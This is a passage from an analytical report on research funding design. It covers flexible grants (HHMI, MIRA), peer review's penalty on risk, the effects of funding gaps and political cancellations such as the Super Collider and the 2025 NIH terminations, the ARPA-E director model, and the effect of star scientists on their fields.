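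Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra flops as a sign of riskier work. But flops rose roughly in proportion to total output, so their share of papers was about the same as in the comparison group. The change in keywords is therefore better evidence of exploration than the number of flops. Failed experiments that went unpublished don't appear in the data.

The weighting may also not have fully corrected for earlier differences between the groups. Nintil points out that the HHMI group already averaged 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners before the appointment. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, an increase of only 16%. This raw increase understates any effect, because career totals include the earlier papers, but it suggests that much of the difference existed before the appointment. The weighting also couldn't account for anything HHMI learned from interviewing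 its finalists.

Azoulay himself lists further weaknesses. The study wasn't randomized, and incomplete budget data made it impossible to separate the effect of the money from that of the rules. HHMI also appointed about 20 investigators a year, while the NIH funded around 2,000 new R01 investigators. Freedom may help the best 20 scientists in a field much more than it would help the next 2,000.

The study probably shows that very good scientists do well with long, flexible funding. The 96% figure is much less certain, and a funder shouldn't expect to reproduce it by changing the length of its grants.

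### Longer and freer grants at the NIH

The NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) has tried something similar on a much larger scale. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) supports all the work that NIGMS funds in a laboratory. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that applicants don't have to list specific aims, so they can change direction, and that the award lasts five years instead of the four typical of the institute's R01s. In return, scientists generally accept less money.

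The first MIRA grants came up for renewal in 2021. NIGMS renewed 86% of them, compared with 45.3% of R01s, according to FASEB, a federation of biology societies. For scientists who had started as early-career investigators, the renewal rates were 72% and 33%. In the two-period example, a researcher who fails needs a 67% chance of keeping the grant, which is below the MIRA average and above the R01 average. But these averages include everyone, and researchers whose main idea had failed probably did worse.

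NIGMS also compared MIRA holders with similar R01 holders. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports that established scientists with a MIRA published more papers a year. Early-career scientists from the first cohorts did too, but later cohorts showed no difference. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH, which should leave them more time for research. This was an early analysis by the funder itself, and more papers don't necessarily mean more breakthroughs.

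*Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026) reports that by 2025, more than 70% of the scientists with an R01-type grant from NIGMS held a MIRA. This shows that a public agency can run person-based grants on a large scale, which answers part of the objection to the Howard Hughes model, but it doesn't show that the scientific gains are equally large. That is also becoming harder to test, because over 95% of the institute's new early-career awards are now MIRAs and few comparable scientists remain outside the scheme.

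The NIH Director's Pioneer Award is closer to HHMI in generosity. It pays about $700,000 a year for five years and goes to roughly 5% of applicants. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) used citations and expert reviews to evaluate the first three years of awards, with matched R01 grants among the comparison groups. Nintil describes the results as apparently great, but the evidence has the same problem as HHMI's, since the winners are unusually strong scientists with unusually large budgets.

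A related award for early-career scientists, the New Innovator Award, allows a closer comparison. IDA, a nonprofit that evaluates government programs, compared winners with finalists who missed out. The two groups reported no statistically significant differences in tenure, employment or laboratory growth. Of the career measures, only how often their work appeared on journal covers differed significantly. These measures cover careers rather than discoveries, but the result is a reason to suspect that some of the apparent benefit of elite awards comes from choosing people who would have done well anyway.

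### Length on its own has a small effect

All these schemes change several things at once. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effects of a grant's size and length by asking a representative sample of American professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. The professors could imagine spending it on any project.

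Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% changed the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

These answers are about hypothetical grants, and people may not know how they would behave with real ones. But they fit Manso's model, since a longer grant can't protect someone who may lose their job. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more for who applies than for how the winners work. If so, a funder that offers long, flexible grants will attract adventurous scientists but won't make cautious ones much bolder.

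In a survey of scientists who received Fast Grants, a program that funded research quickly during the pandemic, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies' demands didn't constrain them. This is compatible with the small effect of grant length if the main constraint is what reviewers will approve.

### Do reviewers punish risk?

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01-type grants between 1980 and 2015. Lacking an agreed measure of risk, they used four and, on each, compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

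| What counts as risky | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Topics far from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topics far from what others in the field study | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The penalty for changing topics was just as large when the scientist had proposed the change and reviewers had approved it. New investigators faced larger penalties on most of the measures.

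Some penalty for risk is reasonable, because a funder should turn down bad gambles. To judge whether the penalty was excessive, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at the grants that the NIH renewed. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that pass should do better than the safe ones. Later patents did cite papers from the risky grants more often. But for grants with extreme results, this pattern reversed after Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for earlier productivity.

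The evidence is only suggestive. All four measures are based on what a grant produced, so they can't fully distinguish a risky project from one that went badly. The penalties did remain, however, after adjustments for the number and quality of papers. Some scientists also may not have applied for renewal. On the other hand, the data exclude proposals that reviewers rejected at the start, which may have been the riskiest.

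Novel research had a higher chance of renewal, but risky research did not. This seems at first to contradict studies of the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up to fund high-risk science. Reinhilde Veugelers and her colleagues found that ERC applicants with a record of novel work were less likely to win a grant (reported in Stephan and Franzoni, *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, 2023). The result was robust for early-career applicants but not for established ones. A Swiss study also found that scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings.

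The most likely explanation is that the studies cover different stages. The European studies cover grant applicants, while the NIH data cover work that reviewers had already approved and could judge by its results. Reviewers may distrust a novel idea in a proposal but still reward it once it has produced good papers.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) found that early-career scientists who won an ERC grant were more likely to do risky research afterwards than those who applied and lost, but established scientists were not. Myers and Tham found nearly the opposite, that only tenured professors responded to longer grants. But winning a large grant is a much bigger change than getting an extra year on one. An ERC grant may give a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives an older one.

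### How review filters out risky ideas

Stephan and Franzoni describe several ways ordinary review can do this unintentionally. Reviewers often want to see preliminary results, so a scientist may have to do part of the project before getting money for it. Scientists who wanted to determine a protein's structure usually had to grow crystals of it first, and they had a saying, "No crystal, no grant".

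Group discussion can make the problem worse. In one experiment, reviewers tended to lower their score when they learned that a colleague had given a lower one, but did not raise it after seeing a higher one. Agencies also usually average the scores. *Choose Your Moments* points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a proposal that two reviewers love and a third hates can lose to a proposal that all three find acceptable.

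Some funders have given each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. About half of the projects that Denmark's Villum Foundation funded this way, and all of those at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, would have been rejected based on their scores. So golden tickets change which projects get money, but these figures don't show that the projects are better. Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the tickets.

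A golden ticket also can't help a proposal that never reaches the panel's final discussion. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that the main bias against very risky applicants occurs in the first stage of selection, when reviewers see only a CV and a short description of the project.

Azoulay (Brookings, 2023) proposed four kinds of randomized experiment on NIH review. These would give much better evidence than comparisons of past grants, because they would assign proposals to different kinds of review at random.

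### Can reviewers foresee success?

Reviewers' caution would matter less if they could reliably recognize the best ideas. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied about 130,000 funded NIH grants (their paper is annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse (a typical distance from the average) had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer highly cited papers. The relationship held after they adjusted for the applicant's past publications and grants, so reviewers seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the CV.

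This ability is real but modest, and an average difference of 19% leaves plenty of room for individual mistakes, such as the reviewers' advice to Capecchi. The study covers only funded grants, so it can't show what the rejected applicants would have discovered. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe the wider evidence on whether review predicts scientific impact as mixed.

Stephan and Franzoni propose asking reviewers to rate separately how valuable a result would be and how likely it is. A computer would then multiply the two numbers and add the value of any useful by-products. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of a result worth 10, and another has a 15% chance of a result worth 100. Their expected values are 9 and 15, so the second should rank higher. A reviewer who gives a single overall score may focus mainly on the second project's 85% chance of failure.

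The Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting platform Metaculus later tried this kind of scoring in a small pilot, in which reviewers forecast the chance and impact of particular research outcomes. A pilot can show whether reviewers are able to make such forecasts, but checking their accuracy takes years and many more projects. Even then, a funder would need forecasts for projects it rejected, and nobody can score those unless someone else pays for the work.

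Separate scores also don't remove the need for judgment. If reviewers can't tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance, the second project's expected value could be 5 or 15, and the ranking would depend on which number they happened to write down.

### When the program has one fixed goal

Extra papers, citations and patents help a single-goal program only if they concern that goal. Howard Hughes investigators changed topics more than their peers, and the director of an HIV vaccine program might see such changes as a loss of staff. If freedom doubles the number of breakthroughs per scientist but half of the scientists move to unrelated questions, the program gets no more breakthroughs on its goal than before.

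Doubling the rate of breakthroughs may also be far from enough when a goal depends on several of them. Suppose a program has to solve five independent problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. Its chance of solving all five is 1 in 100,000. Doubling each chance to 20% makes success 32 times as likely, but the chance is still only 1 in 3,125.

In another respect, a fixed goal strengthens the case for tolerating failure. Safe research usually adds to general knowledge, but it may add nothing to a goal that no known method can reach. In the two-period example, the known method would then be worth 0 to the program, while the new one would still be worth 1.5 even if failure ended the grant. But safe publications still help the researcher's career, so to the researcher the known method is still worth 2 and the new one 1.5. The researcher therefore chooses the known method, and the program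 funds two periods of safe research that bring it no closer to its goal.

A program can reduce this conflict by fixing the goal and leaving the methods open, so that a team whose approach fails can try another without losing its funding. But Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a brave project that failed and a bad idea can look the same from outside, because neither produces a paper or a product. The person in charge needs to understand the work well enough to tell them apart, which is one argument for the active program directors at agencies such as DARPA.

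How soon to stop an approach remains disputed. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that favors starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the list of projects is fixed in the model, whereas real scientists won't propose slow ideas to a funder known for stopping projects early. This objection is weaker for a program with a fixed goal, because its director can commission the slow work directly and promise in advance not to judge it too early.

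## Unstable funding and political cancellation

A director can promise a team several years to find a new approach only if the money lasts that long. Funding may arrive late and leave a gap, it may surge and then stop growing, or the funder may cancel the program.

Even a small yearly risk of cancellation adds up. If the risk is p in every year, the chance that a program survives for n years is (1 − p)^n:

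| Yearly risk | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

At a 5% annual risk of cancellation, a 15-year program will probably lose its funding before it finishes, even if the science goes perfectly. If a ten-year program slips to fifteen years, its chance of survival falls from 0.60 to 0.46. Real risks aren't constant. They jump when a government changes or a budget crisis arrives, so the table is a guide to the size of the problem rather than a forecast.

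### Gaps between grants

NIH grant renewals sometimes come late, for example because Congress hasn't passed a budget. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) uses payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories that waited more than 30 days for a renewal with laboratories that waited less. The NIH eventually renewed all of these grants, so the comparison concerns delay, not rejection.

When a grant's renewal was interrupted, laboratories with a single major grant spent 52% less over the 16 months around the expiry date, and 96% less in the worst month. They took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Laboratories with several major grants kept their spending steady, apparently because they could draw on their other grants.

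Most of the reduction was in payments to staff, and some of those people didn't come back. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the payment records to tax data. They found that an interruption made staff in single-grant laboratories 3 percentage points more likely to no longer be working in the United States, a 40% increase, but found no such effect in laboratories with several grants.

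The delays weren't random, and the NIH may renew its preferred projects first, so the interrupted laboratories may have been somewhat weaker to begin with. Tham also couldn't observe funding from the universities themselves, and the publication estimates were too imprecise to show whether output fell. But a program that depends on a few specialists can suffer badly from losing one, regardless of how the average number of papers changes.

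Larger cuts do measurably affect output. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, studied temporary drops of at least 40% in federal money for a narrow field. Affected researchers published about 15% less, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more cited. Companies replaced part of the money, and researchers became about twice as likely to patent, though the extra patents were lower in quality and more often owned by companies. So a program might survive a cut by finding a private sponsor, then drift toward what the sponsor wants.

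### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US government doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, then held it roughly flat, so inflation reduced its real value. Supporters in Congress had wanted to spread the increase over ten years. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the rapid growth and sudden slowdown caused substantial problems in the research job market.

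When an agency's budget stops growing, the number of new grants can fall even if the budget doesn't. Suppose an agency supports 4,000 four-year grants at a time and awards 1,000 new ones a year. Its budget then grows enough to support 800 more grants each year for five years, until it can support 8,000. New awards rise to 1,800 a year for the first four years, then to 2,600 in the fifth, when the 1,800 grants from the first year end and free up their money. In the sixth year the budget stays flat, so the agency can make only 1,800 new awards, 31% fewer than the year before.

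The number of applicants keeps rising. Valdivia pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology that an American PhD takes more than seven years on average. A student who started in 1998 would thus have looked for a job after the boom ended, and many young scientists spent years in low-paid postdoctoral positions.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* adds that doubling the NIH's budget did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research. This is hard to establish because we can't observe what the NIH would have produced if its budget had grown smoothly. Valdivia credits the extra money with building the infrastructure for modern genetics.

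Valdivia and Ben Clark also examined the history of federal research budgets and found that sudden increases tend to fade. This is much less dangerous for a program that can finish before the increase ends. NASA's budget fell steeply at the end of Apollo, but by then astronauts had landed on the Moon.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was going to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel about 54 miles long under Texas. When President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, the Department of Energy put the cost at $4.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) gives $5.3 billion for the same year, possibly because it treats inflation differently. The official estimate later rose to $5.9 billion and then, in early 1991, to about $8.25 billion, though one internal estimate from autumn 1990 was $11.8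 billion. By June 1993, GAO expected the total to exceed $11 billion.

Poor management was partly responsible. GAO (1993) found that the contractor had given its cost-tracking system low priority, and that construction work budgeted at $1.26 billion was on course to run $630 million over. AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) warned that such findings would make it harder to win annual funding from Congress.

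The project needed that appropriation every year, while Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and critics said the country couldn't afford both the collider and a space station. The Clinton administration decided to stretch out construction, according to AIP. This would lower the annual cost but raise the total cost. GAO estimated that yearly funding limits would add $1.6 to $2.4 billion, and the higher cost gave opponents a better argument.

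In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted by nearly two to one to end the project. The Senate voted to keep it, but the House refused again in October, and Congress cancelled it that month. The project had spent $2 billion and finished 14 miles of tunnel, according to a history on RootsWeb. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) estimated that shutting everything down would cost another $568 million, not including a $539 million refund that Texas was demanding.

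Some of the science happened anyway. European physicists and their partners built the Large Hadron Collider, with roughly a third of the size and energy, in an existing tunnel near Geneva. In 2012 they used it to find the Higgs boson, the particle both machines were meant to look for. The larger machine might have allowed discoveries that the smaller one can't, but nobody knows whether there is anything more to find at those energies.

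The case also shows how hard it is to predict cancellation. In April 1992, GAO told Congress in *Federal Research* (1992) that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, but the project was cancelled eighteen months later.

### The grant terminations of 2025

Until recently, American scientists could treat a grant they had already won as fairly safe. The NIH terminated fewer than six grants midway in the 13 years before January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). It terminated 2,291 between February and August 2025, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Those grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which the NIH withdrew $2.45 billion.

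Other counts differ, partly because the NIH later reinstated many grants. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service put the number of terminations at 1,392, with $539 million unspent.

Harvard and the University of California system held almost half of the grants in Oliveira's count, so the average yearly risk is a poor guide to the risk for any one laboratory. The grants had produced over 14,000 publications, so Oliveira and colleagues seem to go too far in thinking that the money already spent was probably wasted. Unfinished clinical trials are a clearer loss because stopping a trial early may leave its question unanswered. HealthDay's *Grant funding disruptions affect one in 30 clinical trials* (2025) reports that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded trials lost their grants, though some of the 383 had already finished.

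The number of NIH-funded investigators fell by 4.0% in 2025, the first drop in a decade (CIDRAP, *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*, 2026). Some laboratories suffered much larger losses. Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist whose laboratory emptied after its funding stopped, told Michigan Public that the loss had set his work back a decade (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, 2026). He is 60 and doubts he can recover.

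Political pressure can change what researchers study or write without reducing how much they produce. *Science under Threat?* (2026) studied economists after federal officials began screening grants for certain words. Economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money used those words less, even in papers without federal funding, but their output did not fall relative to other economists' output.

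It is too early to measure the effect on discoveries, and evidence from the 1970s suggests that it could take decades to show. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the US military withdrew from university research, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. In the most affected technologies, defense patents that drew on science rose at first and only later began a long decline. Someone who checked after a few years might have concluded that the cuts were harmless or even useful.

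### NASA in 2026

The White House's budget request for 2026 proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress instead kept the agency's funding roughly level, but by then NASA had already lost staff. About 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22% of the total, left during 2025 under a government-wide drive to reduce the workforce. GAO reported in July 2026 that the losses had affected 25 of the 36 projects. DAVINCI, a planned probe to Venus, lost several of its leaders and had to scale back work meant to reduce its risks. NASA has since resumed hiring, but the request for 2027 again proposed a large cut.

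Most projects nevertheless met their targets. Of the 18 building and testing hardware, two reported new delays totaling two months, and three reported new cost overruns totaling $501 million. These figures are only partly reassuring, because most date from January 2026, soon after the departures, and remaining staff had taken over the work of those who left. NASA was also still reviewing the estimates for most of its lunar projects, so any new delays there would not yet appear.

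The lunar program, Artemis, changed for different reasons. In February and March 2026, NASA paused three projects: the Gateway station, an upgraded version of its large rocket, and the launch tower for that version. The agency wanted to fly a standard rocket more often and reduce the risk of the first landing. All three projects also faced serious schedule problems. NASA may reuse Gateway's power module in a nuclear propulsion test and parts of the station's living quarters in a Moon base.

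### When cancellation is the right decision

Money already spent is a poor reason to continue. In October 1993, the question for Congress was whether the Super Collider's results would be worth the $9 billion or more still to be spent, and a reasonable person could have said no. GAO expected the amount already spent to protect the project, but that argument can protect a hopeless project just as well. The Human Brain Project, for example, kept its funding to the end.

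Suppose a funder starts ten 15-year programs, of which three can succeed, and reviews them all after five years. The review is correct 80% of the time. On average, the funder keeps 2.4 of the good programs and 1.4 of the bad ones. It pays for 88 program-years instead of 150 and gets 2.4 successes instead of 3. Each success takes about 37 program-years instead of 50, and the funder can spend the savings on new attempts.

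Stopping programs early helps only if the decision depends on how the program is going. A review that stopped programs at random would save money but raise the cost of each success, because the funder would have paid for the early years of good programs that never finished. The 2025 terminations largely targeted topics and institutions, so they were a poor way to remove failing projects. NASA's decision about the upgraded rocket looks more like a useful review, since the project was late and an alternative existed. The Super Collider's cancellation falls somewhere in between.

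Setting stopping conditions in advance would make the two kinds of cancellation easier to tell apart. It would also help a director tolerate the failure of one approach without giving outsiders a reason to end the whole program.

### Designing a program to survive

The evidence is strongest for having several sources of money, at least for laboratories, where Tham's comparisons show that a second grant protects both spending and jobs. For whole programs, the benefit depends on whether one funder can support the program alone. If one can, and each of two funders has an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, adding the second raises the program's chance of lasting 15 years from 0.46 to 0.71. If the program needs both, its chance falls to 0.21. The Super Collider needed more than one funder, because its budget counted on foreign contributions that were never secure. Valdivia argues that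 the US nanotechnology initiative benefited from having many agencies and many uses, but this is only one example, and agencies of the same government can also cut their budgets together.

Having money in hand also protects researchers. In the study by Babina and colleagues, those who had recently won an award were shielded from cuts to their field. An endowment could protect a whole program in the same way. To spend $50 million a year for 15 years, with returns of 3% after inflation, a program would need about $600 million at the start. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute shows that an endowed funder can last for decades, but it is only one case. An endowment also removes the yearly pressure to justify the work, which could let a failing program continue.

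Paying for each grant in full at the start is a cheaper form of protection, and the NIH began doing more of this in 2025, but the same budget then pays for fewer new grants. The success rate for applications fell from 19% to 13% in a year, although a 13% rise in applications accounts for some of the drop. Even after paying in full, the government can terminate a grant and keep whatever the laboratory hasn't spent.

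The evidence for dividing programs into separately useful stages comes mainly from individual cases. At a 5% yearly risk of cancellation, a program has a 77% chance of completing a useful five-year stage, but only a 46% chance of completing a 15-year project that is useful only when finished. Some of Gateway's hardware may be useful even without Gateway. The Superconducting Super Collider, however, couldn't accelerate particles around a ring with only 14 miles of its 54-mile tunnel. Some goals can't be divided, and forcing them into stages would add cost.

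Early useful products should help by giving people outside the program a reason to defend it. The Human Genome Project released its sequences as it went along, so other biologists were using them years before the project ended. But early success can also remove the reason for funding a program. NASA cancelled the last three planned Apollo landings after the first had succeeded, because the United States had already won the race that Congress was paying for.

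## Program leaders and star scientists

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, was very good at persuading Congress to pay for Apollo, but he was a lawyer, and the engineer Wernher von Braun led the rocket design. People call both jobs leadership, but a program director controls the money, while a star scientist has ideas that other researchers follow. Evidence that star scientists matter doesn't show that directors do, so the two need separate studies.

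### How the ARPA model works

The best-known design for the director's job comes from DARPA, and in 2007 Congress authorized a copy for energy research, ARPA-E. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe what the two agencies share. A director's term goes roughly like this:

1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer for three to five years, outside the usual civil service rules.
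2. The new director spends up to 18 months looking for a neglected technical problem and designing a program around a measurable target. One ARPA-E program wanted ways to store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour.
3. Colleagues criticize the plan, and the head of the agency decides whether to fund it. A program might have $30 million for ten teams.
4. The director picks the teams. DARPA doesn't ask for outside peer review. ARPA-E does, but its directors can overrule the reviewers.
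5. Each team agrees on milestones and reports every quarter. The director can change the milestones, schedule or budget, or recommend ending the project.

A director who will leave in three years has no career at the agency to protect, which makes bold choices easier. But directors have usually left before anyone knows how their programs turned out, which also makes it easier to be careless.

Howard Hughes investigators can change direction when they like, but the ARPA model gives much of that freedom to the director. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that after scientists won a grant, their papers moved closer to its topic, compared with the papers of similar scientists. A program with a fixed goal needs this kind of shift, which was largest for ARPA-E.

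Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues suspect that the parts of the ARPA model work best together, because a director who picks risky projects also needs the power to stop them, but nobody has tested this. The first acting leader of the health agency ARPA-H worried about building an agency with "all the ARPA window dressing and none of the substance", according to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* in Issues in Science and Technology.

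### How often directors overrule reviewers

ARPA-E is a good place to study directors' choices because directors are free to ignore reviewers' scores and the agency keeps those scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. About three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and directors chose 31% of the proposals.

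For each program, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won on scores alone. In one battery program, the director funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the nine with the highest average scores would have won. Of 165 finished projects across the agency, 55% had scored too low to win this way. If directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69%, so directors gave the scores some weight, but not much.

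They also liked proposals that divided the reviewers. What seemed to help was one very high score, while a very low score from somebody else did little harm. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 would therefore tend to beat one with three 3s. (The link with disagreement itself became statistically insignificant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the link with a high top score became stronger.)

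The table compares the low-scoring projects with the rest, after adjusting for program, budget and type of organization. The ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| Early result | All projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
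| Market interest, such as private funding | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the low-scoring projects did equally well on average. That is the best estimate, but the ranges are wide enough to allow for a large difference in either direction. When proposals were ranked by their lowest score, the projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of 15 comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

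If reviewers could predict results and directors knew nothing more, the low-scoring projects should have done worse. Either the scores predicted results poorly or the directors were good at finding exceptions. The data don't show which, partly because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have produced. Publications and patents are also, at best, early signs of success. ARPA-E hopes for a few enormous successes, and a sample of 165 young projects may not contain any.

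### Milestones, redirection and early endings

Every quarter, ARPA-E directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. About a third of red projects improved by the next quarter. Some that were red for several quarters in a row still ran to the end, though a rule that stopped every project after two red ratings would have ended them early.

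Directors added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects. The true share is probably higher, because the records often omitted changes to a target or a due date. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out what the team had learned and might set an easier target. Directors might also set harder milestones for teams that met theirs comfortably.

Directors ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, which is few for an agency with a reputation for stopping failures quickly. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. Projects last only two or three years, so a director can often let a weak one end on schedule.

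In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that directors changed budgets and schedules more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that directors cut the right projects, though the cuts may have caused some of the difference by stopping teams from finishing papers or patent applications.

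### What happened to the companies

Supporters of ARPA-E often point to the companies that came out of it. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the agency has given over $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects, leading to at least 173 new companies that have raised $15.2 billion in private equity. These totals don't show how much would have happened without the agency.

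*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young cleantech companies. Over the next four years, the funded startups patented at about twice the rate of similar companies. They had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving, being acquired or going public. But with only 25 funded startups, the venture capital result is compatible with anything from 30% less money than similar companies to five times as much.

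Companies funded by ARPA-E did better in business than applicants the agency had rejected. The rejected applicants raised venture capital at only about a tenth of the rate of ordinary clean technology startups, even though ARPA-E had publicly encouraged them. Perhaps companies that apply to ARPA-E have unusually difficult technology, and the grant lets the winners catch up. Or perhaps ARPA-E's directors could tell which applicants were weak. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study left out startups that grew out of university projects.

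*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a second National Academies review, in August 2026, again found that funded companies gained more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected ones. The same doubt applies to this finding, because directors choose the companies they think will do well. Grist adds that after about 40% of grants, other companies began copying a technology that a startup had shown to be feasible. Comparisons between funded and rejected companies can miss this benefit, and may even make ARPA-E look less effective if the comparison group includes the imitators.

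### The comparison nobody has made

To measure how much a director matters, researchers would have to run the same projects under a different director. An ARPA-E director typically creates only one program, so researchers can't tell from the data whether it succeeded because the director was talented or because the topic was easy.

Changes of director are the closest substitute. Because terms are short, 70% of the projects in the National Academies' first review changed director at least once. These projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a red rating, and they were more likely to lead to a patent application. So a handover seems to do little harm when the milestones are already in writing and support staff stay on. That is mildly reassuring for ARIA, a British agency whose guaranteed-safe AI program has also changed director. These results don't show that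 directors are interchangeable, because the agency under review presumably chose replacements as carefully as it had chosen the original directors, who had already designed the programs and picked the teams.

An agency could learn much more by having two directors choose separately from the same proposals, then funding a random sample of those they disagreed about. The results would affect whom it hires. Lowry reports that ARPA-E has shifted toward late-career directors and people from national laboratories, and that a large majority have never worked at a startup. The review committee wants a wider mix of backgrounds, but nobody knows which ones lead to better programs.

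### When a star scientist dies

The evidence on star scientists is better because some of them die suddenly in mid-career, at times unrelated to how their field is going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died. After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. For a star with 50 collaborators, that is a loss of about three or four people's work, in addition to the star's own.

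The fall was sharper for collaborators whose research overlapped more with the star's, according to MIT News. Working in the same place or being personally close mattered less. Collaborators therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas and criticism that nobody else could replace, more than access to equipment. Losing equipment should have hurt those nearby most.

The economist Fabian Waldinger found a similar pattern when he studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, which began in 1933. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs did not become measurably less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. Losing a coauthor did reduce their productivity. An early version of his study estimated the fall at about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry for a coauthor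 of average quality.

In later work, Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. One reason the loss of scientists did lasting damage was that departments hired weaker scientists afterwards. So a star may matter as much for attracting good people as for helping those already there. But Nazi Germany was an extreme setting, and a program that loses its star today can recruit from all over the world.

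Star scientists also seem to keep other researchers out of their subfields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published far less in those subfields. Everyone else published about 8% more, according to the abstract of an earlier version in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many were by scientists new to the subfield.

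Both effects can come from the star's productive approach and sense of which problems are worth attempting. These help collaborators do well, but they also lead many people in the field to think like the star, and those people will probably review an outsider's papers and grant proposals. An outsider with a different approach can sensibly choose to work on something else, even if the star has never blocked anyone. This deterrent partly outlasts the star, since newcomers mostly entered subfields where the remaining scientists were less hostile to outside ideas.

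An 8% rise doesn't prove that a field is better off without its star, and some of the newcomers would have done good work elsewhere. A shared approach saves a program years of argument if its star is right, but if the star is wrong, the people most likely to notice the mistake have stayed away.

### One man in both jobs

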